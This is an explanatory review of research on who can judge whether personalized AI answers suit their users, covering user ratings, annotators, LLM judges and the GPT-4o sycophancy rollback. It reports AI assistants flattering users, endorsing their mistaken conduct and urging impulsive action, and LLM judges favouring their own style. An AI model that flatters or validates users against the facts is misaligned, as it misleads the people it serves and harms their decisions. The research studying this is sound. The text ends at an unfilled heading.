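# Who can judge whether a personalized AI response fits its user: the user, an outside annotator, or the outcome

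## What does it mean for a response to fit its user, and who can judge it?

AI assistants built on large language models increasingly personalize their answers, using known or inferred information about the user. This information may come from earlier conversations, preferences entered on a settings page, or details in the question itself. An answer can be personalized without helping the user, so someone has to judge whether it helped. That could be the user or an outsider who reads the response on the user's behalf. Developers can also look at what happened to the user afterwards instead of relying on opinions.

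Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to quit a job and start a business. The assistant knows from an earlier conversation that the user has enough savings to live on for six months. It could praise the plan and the user's courage, and suggest a to-do list for the first week. Or it could bring up the savings, and ask when the user expects the first income and what happens if none comes before the money runs out. Assume that both answers are accurate, clear and about equally long.

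### What a rating can capture

A reader who gives one of these answers four stars out of five may be reacting to some combination of general quality, pleasantness and fit. General quality covers what would serve almost any reader, such as correct facts and a complete reply. Pleasantness is how agreeable the response is to read, and praise easily raises it. Fit is how well the response serves this user's own needs, goals and tastes. The two answers about the business are equal in general quality, and the applauding one is more pleasant. The candid one fits better, assuming the user wants to avoid running out of money, because it accounts for the fact that sets this user's situation apart.

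An assistant can complete a task well without fitting its response to the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests 20 assistants on simulated users with different personas, scores the task separately from the user's "needs", meaning how the user asked to be helped. The assistants earned their highest average task score (78.71) and their lowest average needs score (37.13) with a self-doubting persona. In the travel tasks, they scored 97.69 on needs with a sceptical user who wanted comparisons, but 63.93 with a user who wanted a brief recommendation and then a chance to reply. Because the users were simulated, these results show that such gaps can occur but not how large they are among real people.

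Fit itself has two parts. Taste covers tone, length and format. Need covers the user's constraints, risks and goals.

Tastes differ even about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. Need depends more on circumstance. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. Advice to quit a job, for example, is much riskier for someone with six months of rent in the bank than for someone with a working spouse and a paid-off house.

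The distinction affects whose judgment should count. If the user says an answer was too long, others have little basis to dispute it. But whether six months of savings will sustain a new business is partly a question of fact, and the user may not know the answer or may not want to face it. The boundary is not always clear, though. Someone who stops reading at the first hint of criticism may need a gentle tone to take in the point about savings at all.

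### First-person and third-party judgment

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in a footnote. First-person evaluation comes from the people the personalization is for and reflects their own preferences and values, while third-person evaluation comes from external annotators who work from a description of the person. Slightly more broadly, a first-person judgment is a rating or choice by the user the response was written for, and a third-party judgment is a rating by anyone else, human or model.

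Whether a rating is first-person depends on who asked the question. PRISM's participants were paid crowdworkers, but their ratings are first-person because each of them rated answers to a prompt they had typed themselves. A spouse or a financial adviser who knows the user well is still a third party.

The simplest first-person judgment is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which OpenAI collects from ChatGPT users. Choosing between two answers takes a little more effort. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. In PRISM, up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. If the would-be founder gives the answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI learns that the founder liked it. A score of 85 would also show how much, but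 neither method rates the praise and the financial advice separately.

Asking users for their reasons is of limited help. PRISM's participants also rated how much each of seven attributes, such as factuality or helpfulness, had mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings were associated with the participant's impression of the answer on that attribute (a standardized association of 0.55) but hardly at all with the matching feature of the text (0.01 in the same model). Some of that gap arises because the text features were crude measures of the attributes. But impressions were also associated with features that the attribute names do not mention, such as length. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative.

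Third-party judgments come from hired annotators or from LLM judges, which are language models used as raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators recruited through Prolific read 175 pairs of dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying. The criteria included tone, clarity and fit to the user's communication style, but not task success. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a setup in which three annotators received the user's relevant attributes and, for each attribute, compared a generic answer with a personalized one on a five-point scale.

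An LLM can judge responses in several formats. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists pointwise judging, where the model scores one response at a time, as well as pairwise and listwise comparison. LLM judges tend to favour whichever response comes first, so *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) randomized the order of the two responses being compared.

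All of these judgments affect what users get next. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes set the site's rankings through a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many paired comparisons into a strength score for each model. Under its former name, LMArena, the site told visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. OpenAI used thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences to compare candidate models in small trials with users, and in an April 2025 update it also added thumbs data as a reward signal in training. So when users mistakenly prefer responses that praise them, their judgments rank the wrong model first and train the next model to praise users more.

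### A simple measurement model

A short formula shows how the wrong answer can win:

rating = fit + weight × pleasantness + random error

Fit is the score a judge would give the response based only on how well it served the user. The weight is how much pleasantness affects the rater's score. Random error covers bad moods, misread sentences and misclicks, and it averages out to zero. The two answers have equal general quality, so it is left out. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a weight of 0.5 and the candid answer's pleasantness set to zero.

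| Answer | Fit | Pleasantness | Weight × pleasantness | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 3.6 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Applauding | 3.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The applauding answer scores 0.4 higher even though its fit is 0.6 lower. The rater ranks the two answers in the wrong order whenever the bonus for pleasantness is larger than the gap in fit. With these numbers, that happens at any weight on pleasantness above 0.3, so the ranking can be wrong even if the rater doesn't care more about pleasantness than about fit.

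Collecting more ratings does not fix this. Suppose that many users in the same position rate both answers, and that random error typically moves a single rating by about one point (a standard deviation of 1, with independent, bell-shaped errors). With one rating of each answer, the applauding answer scores higher about 61% of the time, so the candid one still has a fair chance of leading by luck. With 25 ratings of each, the applauding answer has the higher average 92% of the time, and with 100 ratings, 99.8%. Averaging more ratings reduces the random error but doesn't change the applauding answer's 0.4-point lead, so a developer who collects more data becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

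Measurement theory distinguishes random error from systematic error, or bias. Chehbouni and colleagues, following work in political science, link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Reliability is agreement between repeated judgments, and validity is whether the judgments measure what they are meant to measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid. The hundred ratings of the applauding answer are an example.

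However, not all disagreement between raters is random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The paper traces much of the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, which the experts applied consistently. Averaging such ratings produces a compromise that perhaps none of the experts would defend, rather than a better estimate of a true value.

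Researchers already fit models of roughly this form to real ratings. Chen and colleagues modelled each PRISM rating as a weighted sum of text features, plus adjustments for the conversation, the model and the display order, and an error term. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's rankings. Controlling for style changed several models' ranks, and length was the dominant style factor. Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes.

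Two problems make it hard to estimate the bonus for pleasantness and subtract it. First, both Arena analyses are observational, and Li and colleagues concede that longer answers may also be better, in which case the correction removes some quality along with the style. Second, style is partly a matter of taste, and taste is part of how well a personalized response fits its user. A correction that treats every voter's liking for cheerful answers as a distortion will lower the score of a cheerful answer even when the user wanted one. The formula has separate terms for fit and pleasantness, but actual ratings combine them in one number, and nobody has observed fit directly.

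### Why neither judge is enough

Research on web search faced the same problem earlier, because a search result is also useful or useless to a particular person. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, treat the searcher's own judgment as the gold standard and count an outside labeller's disagreement with it as an error. They note that averaging several labels reduces noise but cannot help when labellers systematically misunderstand what searchers want. Their example is a searcher who types a query only to reach a particular website. Labellers who do not recognise this kind of query will underrate the site, and more labels from the same pool will repeat the mistake.

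An outsider who reads the two answers about the business is in a similar position. Someone who doesn't know about the savings may think the questions about month seven are fussy, and a hundred outsiders who lack that fact will all lean the same way. Kempermann and colleagues found an effect like this with an LLM judge, which rated the same advice as safer for highly vulnerable users when it had no information about them. A user profile supplies some of the missing information but not all of it. Dong and colleagues use the term "persona sparsity" for profiles that lack the information a question depends on. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor does not reveal what they like to drink. In Dong and colleagues' tests, outside annotators often guessed wrong even with a profile. Taking another person's point of view is also hard work. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), who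 compared answers to coding questions on behalf of a persona, said they sometimes skimmed the longer responses and relied on rules of thumb.

The user does not have to guess, so Dong and colleagues call first-person evaluation the gold standard for personalization and even treat it as always accurate. For taste, that is close to true by definition. For need, it assumes too much, because the user judges the response right after reading it, when it may have already changed how they see the matter. In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with and validates its user more than the facts warrant, reported feeling more understood than those with a neutral one. Feeling understood has some value, but it does not mean the user in the example can pay the rent in month seven.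 The user knows how much is in the account, but having just read that the plan is brave may affect their judgment, while an outsider has no stake in the praise but does not know about the savings.

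## How well can outsiders tell what suits a particular person?

Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a response suits a particular user when users have different preferences and the outsider can't work out how this user's differ from the rest. If everyone liked the same answers, outsiders could go by their own taste.

### How much do users differ?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested whether the pooled ranking of models on Arena (then Chatbot Arena) holds for individual users. From a public set of votes by 13,383 users, they kept the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked models by each user's own votes and compared that ranking with the one from everyone's votes, leaving out models the user had never encountered. They report the match as a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated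 and −1 when they are reversed.

The result depended heavily on the ranking method. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains or loses at most 32 points after each comparison. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the pooled ranking is a poor guide for most users and misleads some of them.

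The lower figure is probably due largely to how few votes each user cast. A user with 25 votes has seen 50 answers from a pool of 20 models, or two or three answers per model. Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable with so few comparisons, and a model that happened to win both of its comparisons can top that user's ranking. Elo moves each model only slightly from a common starting score, so a lucky win distorts the ranking less. Gârbacea and colleagues suspect that Elo's higher correlation comes from smoothing towards the aggregate. But each personal Elo ranking uses only that user's votes, so the smoothing pulls models towards the starting score, not towards the order other users prefer. The same votes produced a correlation of 0.43 under Elo, so these users' preferences evidently had something in common with those of the wider group, which the Bradley-Terry rankings failed to capture.

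Noise also lowers the Elo figure. Random error in a user's ranking reduces its correlation with the pooled ranking, roughly multiplying it by the square root of the user ranking's reliability. Reliability is the correlation between two rankings built from separate, equally large batches of the same user's votes. If it were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to an underlying one of about 0.61. If it were 0.19, the underlying correlation would be about 1, and every user could share the pooled ranking. The paper's confidence intervals are for the average across users, so they do not show how stable any one user's ranking is.

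Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics the user asked about and the user's writing style. They trained a model on 97 users and tested it on the other 18. Compared with guessing the average ranking, the model reduced error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. A model can't predict pure noise, so some of the differences between users are probably systematic. But the improvement is likely overstated because the researchers also used the 18 test users to choose the model's design. Some of the predictable differences may also come from what users ask about rather than from their taste. A user who mostly asks about code may favour a model because it codes well, and a stranger with the same questions might agree.

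Most Arena users have voted too rarely for an analysis like this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. As the paper points out, fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to such data treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. Having the same user repeat comparisons in the same context would show how often that user prefers one model to another.

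PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers then gave length less weight in their ratings. This is firmer evidence that tastes differ, because they stated the preference beforehand. So there are individual differences for an outsider to know about, but the Arena data cannot show how large they are.

### Predicting a person's choice from a short profile

Outsiders who know nothing about a user can still partly predict which response the user will prefer, since general quality matters to everyone. In *Search Arena* (2025), a dataset of users' votes on AI systems that search the web, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from careless votes by users, but the paper also stresses that only the person who typed a prompt knows the intent behind it.

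In an early test with 2024 models, Dong and colleagues measured how much a short profile helps a model judge what suits a person. They gave the model a persona (a list of facts about a real person), a question and two possible answers. The model had to predict which answer the person would choose, and the researchers compared its prediction with the person's own choice. Few third-party evaluations include this comparison.

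The test with human judges used OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions put to a panel of Americans. The persona covered age, sex, country, education, citizenship, marital status, religion, party, ideology and income. Thirty crowd workers in the United States judged 300 items, three to each item. Single workers were right 59.6% of the time, and the majority of the three was right 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

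The majority and GPT-4 differ by three items out of 300, or one percentage point. Sampling error alone is about five or six points either way, so the test can't show which did better. These figures come from the June 2024 preprint, where Dong and colleagues call the two comparable. In the abstract of the version published that November, they describe the crowd workers as even worse than the LLM. Either way, people and models given ten facts about a stranger did only moderately better than a coin toss.

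These items are survey answers, though, not ratings of tailored responses. Facts such as party and ideology probably help more in predicting a person's opinion on a public issue than in judging whether advice about quitting a job suits them. Newer models may also draw better inferences from the same ten facts, but they cannot recover a fact that the list leaves out.

Dong and colleagues also ran LLM judges on other datasets, and for three of these they report a judge's accuracy with and without the persona.

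| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which of two AI answers the participant scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | Which survey answer the person gave | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news article the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

PRISM comes closest to a test of fit, because its participants rated AI answers to their own prompts. The LLM judge agreed with users 68.5% of the time without a persona, presumably because one answer was often better for almost any reader. Adding the persona raised agreement by about four points. A developer who finds that a judge agrees with users 73% of the time could easily conclude that it is picking up individual preferences, when most of that agreement reflects what people generally like.

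### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy to persona sparsity. The would-be founder's OpinionQA profile, for example, would include an income but not the six months of savings. An annotator would have to guess the savings from the income, and plenty of people with good incomes have no savings. A longer profile helps only if it contains the right fact, and Dong and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter for a task.

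To let judges signal when a profile told them too little, the researchers asked each one to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings of about 80 or more as high certainty. On a larger OpinionQA set of about 3,000 predictions, GPT-4 was highly certain of 16%. It got about 80% of those right, compared with 60% of the rest. On the 300 items that crowd workers also judged, GPT-4 was right on 79.2% of its 48 high-certainty items, and the crowd workers on 71.4% of their 42. These groups are small and may not contain the same items, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4's high certainty was a more reliable sign of a correct answer than the crowd workers' was.

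GPT-4's certainty depended on what the profile contained. When the researchers cut the OpinionQA persona down to religion alone, the number of high-certainty predictions fell from 480 to 10. GPT-3.5's certainty, however, didn't indicate whether it was right. It was correct on 57% of its high-certainty OpinionQA predictions and 58% of the others.

The filter discards 84% of the OpinionQA predictions, and on PRISM it seems to have kept many pairs in which one answer was better for nearly everyone. Given only the user's religion, GPT-4 still made 92 high-certainty predictions, down from 120 with the full persona, and 88% of them were right. Dong and colleagues explain that the two answers often differed so much in quality that the persona hardly mattered. A developer who evaluates personalization this way would therefore get dependable verdicts mainly where personalization makes the least difference.

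Profiles can also contain errors. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August had an LLM infer users' attributes from their conversations, then hired annotators to check 1,983 of these attributes against the conversations. The annotators doubted or rejected many of them, more often for real conversations than for synthetic ones. GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 doubtful attributes by cause and labeled just over half as overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. An outsider who trusts that profile may prefer an answer with French examples the user doesn't need.

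### Judging on behalf of an invented user

Even a clear statement of what someone wants can be hard to apply. Itzhak and colleagues, in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. They then automated it for coding questions. An LLM rewrote benchmark problems as a particular persona might ask them, and LLM judges compared two models' answers from that persona's point of view.

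Personalizing the wording changed which model won. For a beginner persona, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and in 77% with the personalized wording. Neutral paraphrases raised its win rate only to 6%. If the LLM judges were right, beginners who relied on a standard benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

To check the judges, the researchers asked six graduate students to compare answers on behalf of a novice or an advanced developer. The instructions stated the persona's preferences. For example, the novice valued clarity and detailed explanations, while the advanced developer wanted concise, technical answers. The students judged 32 different comparisons, 24 with original prompts and 8 with personalized ones.

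The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the original prompts, pairs of students chose the same overall winner 94% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the personalized prompts, they agreed 40% of the time, and kappa fell to −0.17, which is worse than chance.

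The second kappa has a standard deviation of 0.58 across pairs of students. It is based on 24 overlapping judgments divided among 15 pairs, fewer than two per pair, so a single disagreement could move a pair's score from one extreme to the other. Itzhak and colleagues call these results noisy and inconclusive, and the figures don't establish that annotators do worse than chance on personalized prompts. Still, the human judgments don't support the reversal in the beginner's comparison. The LLM judges agreed perfectly with one another on the same personalized prompts, but the researchers had selected the items partly because these judges agreed on them. Agreement between students and LLM judges was close to chance, with a kappa of −0.06.

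The students' comments afterwards help explain the difficulty. Personalized prompts contained more requirements and drew longer answers. The students found it hard to tell whether an answer met a technical request that they did not share or fully understand, such as an analysis of how an algorithm's running time grows. A less experienced reader can know that an advanced developer wants technical detail without being able to recognise the right detail. Itzhak and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who resemble the target user more closely.

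The students' ratings of separate qualities suggest the same thing, although they are also few. On the original prompts, pairs of students agreed 98% of the time about which answer had the better tone and style for the persona (kappa 0.94). They agreed only 43% of the time about cognitive load, the mental effort an answer demands (kappa 0.01). An outsider can judge tone from the text, but the effort an explanation demands depends on what its reader already knows.

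The researchers wrote the personas, so no actual novice or developer could confirm any of these choices. Even the kappa of 0.80 on the original prompts shows only that the students had similar ideas of what a novice would like, and those ideas may have been wrong.

### Agreement is not validity

Zhang and colleagues provide a larger example of judges who agree but may not be right. They asked three annotators and five LLMs whether each of 3,969 user attributes should influence the answer to a given prompt. An attribute counted as relevant if it would change the answer in any way, even if the answer didn't mention it.

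| Judges compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.43 |
| Model with model | 0.60 |
| Model with human | 0.30 |

The models' high agreement with one another more likely reflects a shared habit of marking too many attributes as relevant than accurate judgment. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the attributes that the models selected were irrelevant according to the annotators' majority vote.

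In one example, a user described as creative asks about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. A small model, Qwen3-4B, labeled the attribute relevant, reasoning that a creative person might appreciate more examples. After the researchers trained the model on the annotators' majority labels, it rejected the attribute, reasoning that the request was for a basic definition. Across the test items, training raised the share of the model's selections that matched the annotators' from 27% to 61%.

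This brought the model closer to the annotators, but not necessarily to the users. A songwriter asking that question might have welcomed examples from composing. The annotators were also selected partly for how well they agreed. Zhang and colleagues began with seven in a pilot, removed two whose answers were far from the others', and then chose three whose kappas with one another were between 0.4 and 0.6. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it partly determined the human agreement of 0.43 and could have excluded someone with unusual but sincere views. That matters more in a task about individual differences than in one like labelling objects in photographs.

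### Do outsiders prefer personalized answers?

In the last stage of their study, Zhang and colleagues asked the same three annotators to compare personalized answers with generic ones. Five LLMs wrote the personalized answers using the attributes that most of the annotators had marked as relevant, so a bad result could not be due to the models choosing the wrong attributes. The annotators saw the two answers in random order and rated them on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral and higher ratings favoured the personalized answer.

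The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than the generic ones. That figure includes ties, so personalization did not necessarily make more than half of the answers worse. Their average rating was 3.18, barely above neutral. All five LLM judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 for Gemma-4-31B to 4.02 for Llama-3.3-70B. A developer who relied on Llama would therefore conclude that personalization was a clear success.

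The LLM judges' scores also correlated only weakly with the annotators' scores (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.38), partly because the annotators' own ratings had a correlation of only about 0.33 with one another. Llama had the highest correlation with the annotators but also the most inflated average, so a judge can be relatively good at ranking answers and still greatly overstate how much personalization improves them.

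Zhang and colleagues traced some of the inflation to answers that merely mention a personal fact. Such an answer might open with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue as it would for anyone else. In the business example, an answer could mention the six months of savings in its first sentence and praise the plan in the rest. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute, and compared their ratings with those of the other answers.

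Several of the open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes. The annotators rated answers with and without such mentions almost equally, with a difference of 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, rating answers with explicit mentions 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own writing also tended to rate such mentions more favorably as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models. If this pattern holds more widely, a model that judges answers written in its own style will favor that style whether or not it helps the user.

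The comparison was observational, so answers that mention an attribute may also differ from the others in other ways. It also cannot show how users react to hearing about themselves, because the annotators, hired through Prolific, were reading about someone else's interests. A user might be pleased that the assistant remembered an earlier conversation, or uncomfortable that it brought up a health condition, but a stranger has little reason to feel either.

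The same limit applies to the figure of 54.6%. The attributes came from people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while the prompts came from a separate dataset of instructions. The people behind the profiles had not asked these questions and never saw the answers. The annotators' ratings show that the LLM judges disagreed with three careful readers, but not how many users would have found the personalized answers useful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and write that, ideally, the person a response is personalized for should judge it.

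## Do users' own ratings reward flattery and agreement?

Asking users directly, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, avoids the guesswork that outsiders face. But people often ask assistants about their own plans, opinions and behaviour, so they end up rating assessments of themselves. The would-be founder, for example, may have to rate an answer that criticizes a business plan they already like.

Users' own ratings can favour agreement in two ways. Praise is pleasant to read, so it receives the measurement model's bonus for pleasantness. Agreement can also seem more accurate, regardless of how the answer makes users feel. A founder who believes their plan is sound will think that an answer praising it is correct and one questioning it is mistaken, so the candid answer will lose points even if the founder tries to rate accuracy alone. Asking users to ignore tone would therefore remove only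 part of the problem.

In an early study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and concluded that it was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how people rate advice about their own conduct. In each, some participants received replies that endorsed what they had done in a conflict with another person, and others received replies that disapproved of it.

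Two of the experiments used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose four in which readers had ruled against the poster but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined themselves as the poster, without knowing the verdict, and read one reply. In the other experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI in a live, eight-turn chat.

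The sycophantic chatbot in the live chat endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

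| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
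| Belief in having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat most resembles a user's ordinary judgment of a response, because participants rated advice about their own lives. They rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses about half a point higher on quality. With that gap, a candid answer would have to serve the user noticeably better to get the same rating.

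The sycophantic chatbot also left participants more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or change their own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies.

Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been equally in the right on average. The one-point difference in how right they felt therefore came from the chatbots.

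The experiment can't show which of the two chatbots affected participants more, because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers left one out because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could be mostly a reward for endorsement or mostly a penalty for disapproval.

Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many apparently thought they were getting an accurate assessment. This fits the second explanation above, that agreement looks like correctness to someone who already holds the view.

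The other two experiments help to separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of how it is presented. In one, some participants read AI replies in a warm, human-like style and others read replies in a neutral, machine-like style. The style had no significant effect on quality ratings, on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends. Removing the warm phrasing but keeping the endorsement would probably not solve the problem.

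In the other, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower than those who believed that a person had, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the reply swayed them. Users can thus give an answer a lower rating and still be swayed by it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer relies on users' approval to train and select a model. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

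OpenAI added thumbs ratings as a reward signal, but this was only one of several changes, which also included new ways of using memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called the release the wrong decision.

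Over the following weekend, OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later post, it also committed to blocking releases based on testers' concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

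This is OpenAI's own early account, and it gives no figures for the trial. Because the company changed several things at once, the account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Before release, trial users' approval did not warn OpenAI about the problem, although some of its own expert testers sensed that something was off. Feedback from the much larger group of users after release did help the company recognize it. Perhaps some of these users saw faults that the small trial group had missed, or noticed them only after several conversations.

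### Rewarding flattery or penalizing candour?

Because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, their experiments don't show whether users want more flattery than an ordinary assistant already gives them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary assistant in their comparison. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini:

- The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and to keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it.
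- The baseline version had no additional instructions about how to behave.
- The soft-sycophantic version had instructions to begin with agreement and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic version had instructions never to tell users that they were wrong.

The researchers first tested the four versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. The versions differed greatly in how often they ended with the correct answer, though they scored about the same on a general knowledge test without this pressure.

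Each of 200 participants then discussed three policy proposals with one version of the assistant. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated each conversation on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the other versions than for the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

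| Version | Correct on TruthfulQA after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants felt less respected by the objective assistant and were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. They also trusted it less than the baseline, by 0.52 points. But they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, despite the extra flattery, and were slightly less satisfied with both than with the baseline. With about 50 participants per version, the study could have missed a difference of perhaps a quarter of a point.

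One likely reason is that the baseline already agreed with users often. On questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The objective version did so 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. Participants may already have been getting about as much agreement as they wanted from the baseline. A developer who trained on ratings like these would have little reason to make the assistant more flattering, but would have a reason not to make it more candid.

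The study measured accuracy on TruthfulQA but collected ratings from discussions of policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, so it doesn't show that participants preferred wrong answers. The objective version also had instructions to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Participants may have disliked its manner more than its independence, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues found that style had no significant effect on quality ratings, which suggests that manner isn't the whole explanation. But that finding may not apply here, because a neutral reply to an imagined conflict differs from a blunt reply in a debate.

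Participants changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, about equally often with all four assistants. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the baseline. Losing some confidence can be a sensible response to a good counterargument on a contested question, but people may still find the conversation unsatisfying when it happens.

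In a second study, 198 other participants drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, and those who used the baseline added about 9. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails without being shown which assistant had given the feedback, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between assistants. The study therefore gives no sign that the objective assistant helped more on this fairly easy task, and users' low opinion of an assistant is not evidence that it helped them.

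### What voters prefer in training data

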